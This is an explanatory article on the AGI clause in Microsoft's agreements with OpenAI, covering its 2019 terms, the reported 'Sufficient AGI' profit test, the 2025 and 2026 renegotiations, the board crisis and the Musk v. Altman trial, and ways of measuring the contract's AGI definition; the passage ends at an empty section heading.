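# Microsoft's AGI clause in its OpenAI agreements: the original term, the 2025 renegotiation and the 2026 removal

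## The Microsoft and OpenAI partnership and its contracts

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It dated from 2019 and meant that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end or change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The clause's known effects ended on 27 April 2026, when the companies amended their agreement so that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' public wording over those years and concludes from the amendment that the clause is dead. The companies released only a summary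 of the amendment, so the clause may have remaining effects that are not public.

For nearly seven years, Microsoft paid for technology that it stood to lose if the technology became capable enough. The two sides accepted this arrangement largely because of the kind of organization OpenAI was in 2019 and how little money it had.

### Why a nonprofit laboratory needed a large investor

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded mostly by donations. Its tax returns, which appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, show revenue of around $13 million in 2016, when it had 52 employees, and around $33 million in 2017, when it had 99.

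Computing soon cost more than donors could cover. GeekWire's history of the partnership, which draws on more than 200 court documents, reported that OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon's cloud service, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated a similar $50 million of computing from Microsoft over three years. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive wrote that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. In December 2018 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board that February, told Altman what catching up with Google and its laboratory DeepMind would take: "billions per year immediately or forget it".

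A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it cannot raise billions the way a start-up does. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. In a 2018 term sheet, which The Verge also describes, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

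In July 2019 OpenAI said that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" already expressed the idea behind the AGI clause, because it excluded AGI from what OpenAI was offering.

### What Microsoft paid and what it received

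On 22 July 2019, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and an exclusive computing partnership (Microsoft, 2019). The deal included an option for a second billion, according to GeekWire. Further agreements followed in March 2021, for up to $2 billion, and in January 2023, for $10 billion. The total is about $13 billion, which matches the figure in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft also supplied cloud computing and built custom supercomputers for OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in May 2026.

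Microsoft had turned OpenAI down in 2017, and its executives were divided in 2019. Bill Gates wanted the company to build its own AI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, disagreed because he had looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models and "got very, very worried". Nadella sided with Scott.

In return Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's technology and three streams of money.

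Microsoft's first source of income from the partnership was the fees OpenAI paid for computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so part of what Microsoft invested could come back as revenue. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected these fees to bring in the most money if OpenAI succeeded.

Microsoft also collected a revenue share, a percentage of OpenAI's sales. Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony calls it a "profit share", but the companies' own term is "revenue share", which is owed even when OpenAI makes no profit. Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*, put the share at a fifth of OpenAI's revenue and listed it among the burdens on a company with thin margins and continuing losses. GeekWire gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as more than $20 billion, so a fifth would be about $4 billion for that year if the percentage applied to all of it. Microsoft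 also paid OpenAI a revenue share for a time, until the April 2026 amendment ended those payments.

The last stream was the return on the investment itself, which the capped-profit structure limited. In July 2019 Hood wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 partly support her view, as they included a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the money invested.

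### Shares, licences, computing and votes

In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". News coverage has often similarly inferred from one kind of tie between the companies that one controls the other. Owning shares, holding a licence, supplying computing and having a vote are separate ties, and Microsoft has had them to different degrees at different times.

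Until October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI entitled it to a capped return. In that month's recapitalization, OpenAI turned its capped-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, which has ordinary shares and no cap. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A September 2025 memorandum had set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, and new investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank diluted it to about 27 percent. At the $500 billion valuation that GeekWire reports, that stake was worth about $135 billion. The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept special governance rights but holds a smaller stake than Microsoft, as Nadella acknowledged in court. Owning shares does not give a shareholder permission to use OpenAI's technology.

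That permission comes from a **licence**. Its value depends on what the holder gets, and for an AI model the important thing is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker for access. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" while remaining free to release its work itself. Nadella testified that Microsoft also received OpenAI's "know-how", and the company won the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI.

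An exclusive licence stops the owner from granting the same rights to anyone else. Microsoft's licence prevented OpenAI from granting those rights to other companies that might have wanted them, such as Amazon, but OpenAI could still sell its own technology, a right that Nadella said OpenAI had kept. When the licence became non-exclusive in April 2026, Microsoft kept its licence but could no longer stop OpenAI from granting similar ones to rivals.

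Supplying OpenAI with computing does not carry a right to its models. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take on OpenAI's new cloud work before OpenAI could offer it to others, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion, seven-year contract with Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft's licence to the models remained exclusive, as the two companies confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026. Microsoft lost that exclusivity about six months after it gave up its right of first refusal.

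Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, described its position in a deposition as "zero voting rights". When the board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's leaders heard of it 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. They influenced events over the following days by offering to hire OpenAI's staff, at a cost Microsoft estimated at roughly $25 billion, and by commenting on candidates for a new board in text messages with Altman.

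Microsoft did, however, have one formal power close to a vote. Its 2019 investment gave it a right to approve "Major Decisions". OpenAI needed that approval to restructure, pay its partners, merge with another company or dissolve. These decisions required the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Microsoft could not choose OpenAI's chief executive or direct its research, but it could block the restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted in 2025.

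### The versions of the contract

The table below lists the main agreements, based on GeekWire's history and the announcements that Willison collected. The evidence for the 2023 entry is weaker than for the others. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by the news site The Information that the companies had tied AGI to a system able to earn early investors about $100 billion. This second test is called "Sufficient AGI".

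| Date | Main terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion; exclusive computing deal; a commercial licence that stopped at AGI |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion more |
| 2023 | $10 billion more, in January; reportedly, the profit-based test for AGI |
| 28 October 2025 | Stake of about 27 percent; an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI; rights to models and products through 2032, including after AGI |
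| 27 April 2026 | Licence becomes non-exclusive; revenue share to Microsoft runs through 2030 whatever the technical progress, up to a total cap |

### What the public can read

Only the first of these agreements has become public at length, through a lawsuit. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund, and also named Microsoft as a defendant. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* that the exhibits included the 36-page 2019 contract, which defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

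On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jury answered only the questions about timing, so the trial produced many documents but no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk announced he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and there was, in her words as quoted by Fortune (2026), "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. As of early December 2026, no reliable source has reported a ruling on an appeal.

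The public has learned about the later agreements piecemeal, through company announcements, Microsoft's securities filings, testimony and the press. The companies choose what to announce, and they did not disclose the 2021 investment for almost two years. In their joint statement of February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" without giving the definition. The court exhibits are more revealing, but GeekWire cautions that the set it used was a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his case.

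Press summaries can also misstate key terms. GeekWire wrote that under the October 2025 agreement an independent panel would declare AGI. In the text that Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI makes the declaration and the panel verifies it. Under Microsoft's text, OpenAI therefore lost the final decision but kept the power to start the process, which it would have lost under GeekWire's version.

A fuller text of the agreements may yet become public. OpenAI filed for an initial public offering in June 2026, but the filing was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders cannot read it. OpenAI would have to publish a version of the filing before selling any shares, and US companies normally attach their most important contracts. Until then, the 2019 contract is the only public source for the AGI clause's original legal wording.

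## What the original AGI clause ended and why OpenAI wanted it

Microsoft's 2019 licence covered only OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. Any AGI that OpenAI built would fall outside the licence, so OpenAI would not have to cancel the licence to exclude it. The clause therefore depended on someone deciding whether a given system was AGI.

### What a decision by the board would have done

OpenAI's website said that the board of its nonprofit, which then had six members, "determines when we've attained AGI", according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Microsoft's licences to intellectual property (IP) and its other commercial terms would not cover such a system, because they "only apply to pre-AGI technology", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023). OpenAI has since rewritten the page, and the current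 version, *Our structure*, contains neither statement.

Brockman said in July 2019 that Microsoft had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). A Microsoft nominee would have helped decide whether Microsoft's own licence applied.

Press accounts of the contract do not mention any requirement that OpenAI notify Microsoft before declaring AGI, or any procedure for Microsoft to dispute a declaration. The 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit, but *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes only its definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the board as having "sole authority". In October 2025, the companies announced that an expert panel would "now" verify a declaration, which implied that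 nobody outside OpenAI had that role before. Microsoft could probably still have sued over a declaration it considered a pretext, because US courts generally expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith.

### Whether Microsoft would have lost everything

OpenAI's wording suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to pre-AGI technology, because terms that apply to that technology do not stop applying once AGI exists. TechRepublic likewise reports that Microsoft could have gone on using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, and GeekWire writes that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from "future models". Summaries of the clause often suggest a total loss instead. Willison, for instance, writes that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights "null and void".

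Suppose OpenAI had licensed Model A to Microsoft and then trained Model B, which the board found to be AGI. Microsoft would have kept Model A and the products it had built on it, but would have had no right to Model B. Its right to Model C, a cheaper and weaker system that OpenAI trained a year later, is less clear. The terms on OpenAI's website excluded only AGI itself, so Microsoft could have claimed Model C. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft risked losing every version that came after the board's finding, however weak.

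Model A would have become less valuable to Microsoft each year. Microsoft's Copilot tools draw on OpenAI's models, and customers would have compared them with rivals' products running on newer models. The claim that Microsoft would "lose everything" is therefore wrong about its legal rights but closer to the likely commercial result after a few years.

A finding of AGI would have affected more than the licence to the models. In October 2025 the companies said that Microsoft "continues to have" exclusive IP rights, and exclusivity for its Azure cloud in selling programmers access to OpenAI's models, until AGI. The word "continues" suggests that both would have ended at AGI under the earlier terms. The revenue share probably depended on AGI too, since the companies specified in April 2026 that it no longer varied with OpenAI's technical progress. None of these accounts suggests that Microsoft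 would have lost the capped return on its investment.

### The bar on Microsoft building AGI itself

The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic. Without this term, Microsoft could easily have gotten around the AGI clause. It had copies of OpenAI's models and, by Nadella's account, OpenAI's know-how. It could have trained a successor to the last pre-AGI model on its own servers and perhaps reached AGI soon after OpenAI did, whatever OpenAI's board decided.

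The restriction on Microsoft may have been broader than TechRepublic describes. Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which could mean that it previously couldn't pursue AGI at all, even with its own methods. On the narrower reading, Microsoft was always free to pursue AGI without OpenAI's research, but this would have been hard in practice because engineers who had studied OpenAI's methods for years could not easily have shown that a new model didn't use them.

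Microsoft risked being denied OpenAI's AGI after limiting its own ability to build a replacement. Published accounts do not make clear whether this limit would have continued after a declaration of AGI, when OpenAI would have needed it most.

### Why each side agreed

Well before Microsoft invested, OpenAI's founders worried about who would control AGI. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", with five people deciding the doubtful cases. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit company with Musk in charge. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, objected that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that a single company would own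 the intellectual property for AGI, according to Kahn.

OpenAI's profit cap limited how much investors could earn from AGI, and the AGI clause stopped Microsoft, the largest investor, from using the technology. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The company expected AGI to be worth many times the cap.

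Brockman presented licensing as a way to pay for this plan. "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," he told Kahn, adding that OpenAI would withhold even pre-AGI technology if licensing it went against the mission. If the contract gave OpenAI that much freedom in 2019, the AGI clause was not its only protection. Microsoft's rights appear much firmer in later reporting. During the 2025 negotiations, The Information wrote that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 and that only a decision by OpenAI's board could threaten this access.

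According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. In an early 2018 email in the court record, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that a visit to OpenAI the year before had shown him no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Microsoft would lose little by giving up rights to AGI if AGI did not arrive while the contract lasted.

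Microsoft could get the benefits it wanted from pre-AGI technology. In its July 2019 announcement, Microsoft said the partnership would extend Azure's capabilities in large-scale AI systems. An internal slide deck from 2016 had listed other benefits of having OpenAI as a cloud customer, including a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics processors and a chance to attract developers and start-ups. Nadella testified that he and Scott later chose to invest because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches.

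Microsoft stood to lose more from the clause as OpenAI's models improved. By January 2023 it was investing another $10 billion in OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of launch. That year the companies reportedly added the profit-based test for AGI, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI early.

### Levine's thought experiment

In 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined the clause and the profit cap working as OpenAI had promised. In his scenario, quoted by Willison, OpenAI builds a superintelligence, and the board pays investors their capped return, tells them "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. The investors are distraught, but "that is what they agreed to, and they had no legal recourse". The AI soon solves humanity's problems, nobody needs Microsoft products any more, and capitalism ends.

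Levine was joking, but his story follows the terms that investors had accepted. Microsoft's target return was $92 billion, and it was to rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it, as California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports. Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion before inflation. To pay that much, the board in Levine's story would have needed an AI that had already earned the money, or lenders who were sure that it would. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, remarked in court that the terms were "not bad", Nadella replied that the return could also have been zero or negative.

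For the clause to protect the public outside Levine's story, four claims would have to be true:

- A profit-seeking investor should not own AGI.
- The nonprofit's board could recognize AGI.
- The board would be willing to act.
- Ending the licence would end Microsoft's practical ability to use or build AGI.

### Whether a profit-seeking investor should own AGI

OpenAI's founding documents support the idea that private investors should not own AGI. Its articles of incorporation state that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the founders expected harm to the public if a profit-seeking company developed AGI. A company under pressure to produce returns may release a system before it is safe or limit its benefits to those who can pay, and a mistake with AGI could be hard to reverse.

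In March 2018, when Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard of OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm, he asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He said he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

The main reply is that OpenAI needed investors to make progress. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that when the judge asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital, he compared the difference to that "between an ant and a cat". The clause was a reasonable way to meet this need, since it let Microsoft pay for the research without getting the final product.

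More seriously, keeping Microsoft out would not have removed the profit motive. OpenAI's capped-profit company would still have held the AGI, and its investors and employees would have gained from selling it, up to their caps. Keeping Microsoft out also would not have spread control widely. In 2017 the founders feared that one person might control AGI, and control by a board of six is only somewhat better. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn in 2019 that anyone who believed Musk and Altman were acting "for the good of mankind" was fooling themselves.

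In the 80,000 Hours interview *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator and critic of OpenAI, argued that the public suffered a "poignant loss" when the nonprofit gave up exclusive control over AGI in the 2025 restructuring. There are good reasons not to let Microsoft own AGI, but they support the clause only if OpenAI's board would have been a better guardian, which depends on what the board knew and what it could do.

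### Whether the board could recognize AGI

Applying the contract's definition of AGI requires a judgement about much of the economy. By 2024 people already disagreed about whether a model had met it. In his complaint that year, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter*, Musk argued that OpenAI had reached AGI with GPT-4. He cited Microsoft scientists who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

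This is weak evidence that GPT-4 met the contract's test. The scientists called the system incomplete, and Musk, who owned a rival AI company, had an interest in ending Microsoft's licence. But the dispute shows how a board could face pressure to decide that a system is AGI even if most of its users would not call it that.

The board was also poorly informed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of it from screenshots on social media, according to testimony reported by GeekWire. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said in his defence that ChatGPT used existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably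 had not emailed the directors about the release.

If the directors could miss a public launch, they could more easily have missed an advance inside the laboratory, because they would have relied on OpenAI's executives to tell them what an unreleased model could do. The board could probably have recognized an extreme case, such as a system that did almost every office job better than people, but it was much less likely to notice the first system that met the contract's definition.

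### Whether the board would act

The board's willingness to act was tested in November 2023, in a dispute over Altman rather than AGI. On 17 November, four of the six directors fired Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before, but they had not consulted Microsoft and had no legal duty to do so. OpenAI had told investors in its 2018 term sheet that the board's fiduciary duties ran only to the nonprofit.

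Employees began to quit within hours, including Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Brockman testified that he learned of his removal in an eight-minute call and got no reason for it, according to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge. He and several others who had quit started planning a new company. Then Nadella called, and a start-up within Microsoft became another option.

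By Saturday evening Microsoft had designed a new subsidiary for that option, Microsoft RAI Inc., and its lawyers had papers ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and key members of his team. OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to move to the new subsidiary unless every director resigned. Courthouse News reports that Nadella, in court, called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and said Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band", referring to Altman's team.

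By Tuesday, Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott answered "strong no" and then "Strong strong no" to another. GeekWire calls this close to a "shadow veto". But the economist Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to him. California Insider reports that Bret Taylor, who joined at the same time and now chairs the board, testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Altman returned on Tuesday night, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

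The directors had therefore been willing to defy both their chief executive and their largest investor, as declaring AGI might have required, but they could not sustain their decision for a week.

A declaration might have gone better than the firing, which the board never explained well. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the board. If directors could publish test results showing what a system could do, they would have had a stronger position with employees and the public. But a declaration would also have threatened the income of many of those employees. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate for hiring OpenAI's staff included matching their unvested equity, which shows how much they had at stake in the company's commercial success. They could have threatened to leave for Microsoft again. Later directors also knew what had happened to the board that carried out the firing.

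### Whether Microsoft would lose the ability

In May 2023, as his lawyers prepared to inspect OpenAI's documents, Musk wrote in a text message that he was concerned Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", whatever the contract allowed.

A remark by Nadella seemed to support him. Nadella had said of OpenAI, in a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, that "we are below them, above them and around them". At trial, Molo asked him about the remark as possible evidence that Microsoft controlled the company. Nadella said he had been talking about technology. Microsoft had "agency", he told the court, and during the crisis over Altman's firing people needed confidence that it would still have a stake in the AI under development if OpenAI imploded.

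Nadella's explanation is plausible, but it counts against the clause as a safeguard. He was describing a company that could carry on without OpenAI, at a time when OpenAI's board considered everything Microsoft had from OpenAI to be pre-AGI technology. His remark therefore shows that Microsoft could have survived OpenAI's collapse, but not that it could have run an AGI that OpenAI had withheld.

Microsoft could not lawfully have run that AGI without a licence, even if the system was on Microsoft's own computers. The system might well have been there, since OpenAI (2019) said that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider and that the two companies would develop a platform within Azure that would "scale to AGI". Microsoft could have faced a ruinous lawsuit for copying the model weights. But OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's servers to operate its AGI, at least until it could move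 to another provider, which would have given Microsoft considerable influence over how OpenAI used the system.

Microsoft could also have got around the clause by building its own AGI. It would still have had OpenAI's last model before AGI, what its engineers had learned from OpenAI, and the money to hire OpenAI's researchers. The clause barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research, but that would have been difficult to enforce against what people already knew. The clause would probably have delayed Microsoft without stopping it. The length of the delay would have depended on how far OpenAI's AGI was ahead of the model before it, and on how many of OpenAI's researchers stayed.

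## How the contracts defined AGI

*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 2019 contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Before anyone could use the AGI clause, someone had to compare a real system with this definition. The wording closely follows OpenAI's Charter, which states the company's mission and can be vague without causing much trouble. The two companies must be able to tell from a contract whether a particular system falls inside the licence, and Willison points out that this calls for something more concrete.

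### What each term leaves open

**"Highly autonomous"** describes how far a system can carry work through without a person directing it. "Highly" allows for some unspecified amount of supervision. Suppose a system prepares tax returns more accurately than accountants do, and an accountant still reads and signs each one. The signed returns alone don't show whether the system depends on the accountant. It works by itself if the accountant signs only because the law requires it and never changes anything, but it still depends on a person if the accountant catches a serious mistake in one return out of fifty.

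**"Outperforms humans"** does not specify which humans. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites a Stanford institute's finding that advanced systems have passed average human scores in visual reasoning, English-language understanding and competition mathematics. But the average person is a low standard, because most people cannot audit a company or write software. Employers would compare a system with the people they would otherwise hire, and would also consider price. A system that translates documents slightly less well than a professional, at a thousandth of the cost, might take most of the market without outperforming professionals in quality.

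In the contract's definition, "most" applies to the work. Reuters paraphrases the test as whether systems could outperform "most humans at economically valuable work", which changes the test by applying "most" to the humans instead. A system that beat every person at 60 percent of all work but was useless at the rest would meet the contract's definition, but it would fail a test that required it to beat most people at work in general.

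**"Economically valuable work"** is the broadest term in the definition. Reuters describes AGI as matching or surpassing humans at intellectual tasks, as many people do, but the contract doesn't limit the work to intellectual tasks. Read literally, the term includes nursing, bricklaying and cooking, which software cannot do without robots, so the test is much harder to pass. It probably excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. Reuters adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. For example, a teacher's salary is a poor measure of what the teaching is worth.

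### Counting "most" in a small labour market

Even if both companies had agreed on everything else, they could have disagreed about how to count the work that AI does better than people. Suppose a town has 100 workers in five occupations, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time. A new AI system does some of these tasks better than the workers do.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Tasks the system does better |
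|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | 10 of 10 |
| Bookkeepers | 10 | $50,000 | $0.5 million | 10 of 10 |
| Nurses | 30 | $80,000 | $2.4 million | 4 of 10 |
| Builders | 30 | $60,000 | $1.8 million | 2 of 10 |
| Cooks | 20 | $40,000 | $0.8 million | 2 of 10 |

The system is AGI if work is counted by tasks, because it wins 28 out of 50, or 56 percent. It is not AGI if work is counted by occupations, because it can take over only two out of five. Its share is even lower if work is counted by wages, because programmers and bookkeepers earn $2 million of the town's $7 million, or 29 percent.

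Another method combines tasks and wages by spreading each worker's pay evenly over the ten tasks. The system then gets credit for part of what nurses, builders and cooks earn. Its share is $3.48 million, or 49.7 percent, which is $20,000 short of the AGI threshold.

Wages can also change the answer even if the system doesn't change. If the programmers earned $500,000 each, they and the bookkeepers would account for 52 percent of the town's pay, and the system would pass. But if the system did programming so cheaply that programmers' pay fell to $75,000, the two groups' share would drop to 20 percent, and it would fail. A count by wages would therefore need to use pay from before the system went on sale.

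Measuring work by wages probably comes closest to the meaning of "economically valuable". Tasks are easier to test but also easier to manipulate, since anyone can split bookkeeping into thirty tasks instead of ten. An OpenAI board that wanted to declare AGI would have had reason to count tasks, while Microsoft would have had reason to count occupations instead. Published accounts of the contract do not mention a method, so the expert panel the companies agreed on in October 2025 would have had to choose one.

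### Sufficient AGI

Other industries have had to fix contracts with a similar weakness. Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, which let insurers pass on the risk of a hurricane or flood to investors. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a specific location. Drug companies also use an observable trigger when they buy an experimental treatment and promise a further payment if regulators approve it by a certain date.

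Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have tried a fix of this kind in 2023, when they reportedly added the "Sufficient AGI" test. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison, under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

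The number came from OpenAI's profit cap. It was the sum of the limits on each early investor's return, which is the most that OpenAI could ever owe those investors. OpenAI would therefore meet the test once it had a system that could generate enough profit to pay them all in full. There is some logic to ending Microsoft's rights at that point, because an investor about to receive its maximum return has less to complain about. But the amount OpenAI owes its investors has no particular connection to how intelligent a system is.

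#### Being able to earn the money

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI would have had to earn the $100 billion to meet the test. The Decoder's summary of the December 2024 report said the systems "need to generate" the returns. It added that the threshold could be many years away, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The Decoder's later article *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarizes further reporting by The Information, says the AI would not need to have generated the profits. The second version is more likely to be right because it matches the word "ability" in The Information's original sentence.

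Accountants could determine whether OpenAI had earned the money by adding up its profits, but deciding whether it was able to earn the money would require a forecast. For example, OpenAI might finish a model in January and expect it to bring in $25 billion of profit a year for four years. The board could find that month that the model was Sufficient AGI, four years before the last of the money arrived. If a rival released an equally good model in March and prices collapsed, the forecast would be wrong even though OpenAI's model had not changed.

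The published accounts also give no time limit for the forecast. A product that makes $2 billion a year would reach $100 billion in fifty years if people kept buying it. The $100 billion figure looks precise, but deciding whether a system has the "ability" to reach it still requires much of the judgement that a number should have removed.

#### Microsoft's approval

OpenAI's board would reportedly decide whether a system was Sufficient AGI, but Microsoft had to approve the methodology, probably because the decision relied on a profit forecast. A right to approve the method is formally weaker than a right to approve the result, since Microsoft could have accepted a method and then disliked the answer. In practice the two are close, because most disagreement about a profit forecast is about its assumptions, such as how many years to include and how much of the market a product will win. Microsoft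 could have insisted on assumptions that made a positive finding unlikely, though OpenAI might eventually have accused it in court of acting in bad faith.

#### One test or two

It is unclear how Sufficient AGI related to the 2019 definition. The December 2024 report said AGI would be reached "only when" the systems could generate the profits, and The Decoder described the profit test as an addition to the older definition. On this account, a system had to meet both. The later article describes Sufficient AGI as a separate definition within an expanded clause, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. On that account, OpenAI had two ways to trigger the clause, and the older one did not require Microsoft's approval.

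Microsoft's conduct in 2025 supports the account with two routes. The company wanted to remove the clause in that year's negotiations, when OpenAI was years from making a profit and Altman was suggesting that AGI was close. Microsoft would have had little to fear from a declaration that required a $100 billion forecast by a method it had approved. Its concern makes more sense if OpenAI's board could still have relied on the 2019 definition alone. This remains an inference because the text of the 2023 agreement is not public.

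### The $92 billion in Microsoft's board memo

A similar figure, Microsoft's target return of $92 billion, came up at the trial in May 2026. According to GeekWire, it appeared in a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith to Microsoft's board, and a footnote provided for the 20 percent annual increases from 2025.

The Decoder's later article connects the $100 billion figure to Sufficient AGI and gives $92 billion as the maximum profit due to Microsoft at the time of the 2023 investment. The $100 billion may have consisted of Microsoft's $92 billion and about $8 billion for everyone else, but no published document shows this sum, and both reported figures are rounded or approximate.

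The $92 billion was the return Microsoft hoped to collect, while the $100 billion was a threshold for deciding whether a system counted as AGI, and it covered several investors. A single 20 percent increase would have taken Microsoft's figure to about $110 billion, more than the reported total for all the early investors. So from 2025 the threshold either stayed at its 2023 level and no longer matched what OpenAI owed, or it rose along with Microsoft's return. If it rose, it increased by about $18 billion in the first year alone.

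The October 2025 recapitalization made the test even harder to interpret because it removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, leaving no maximum profit for a system to be able to generate. Yet the companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. They may have written a fixed dollar amount into the contract, or they may have already dropped Sufficient AGI in October and been referring to the 2019 definition.

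### Three hard cases

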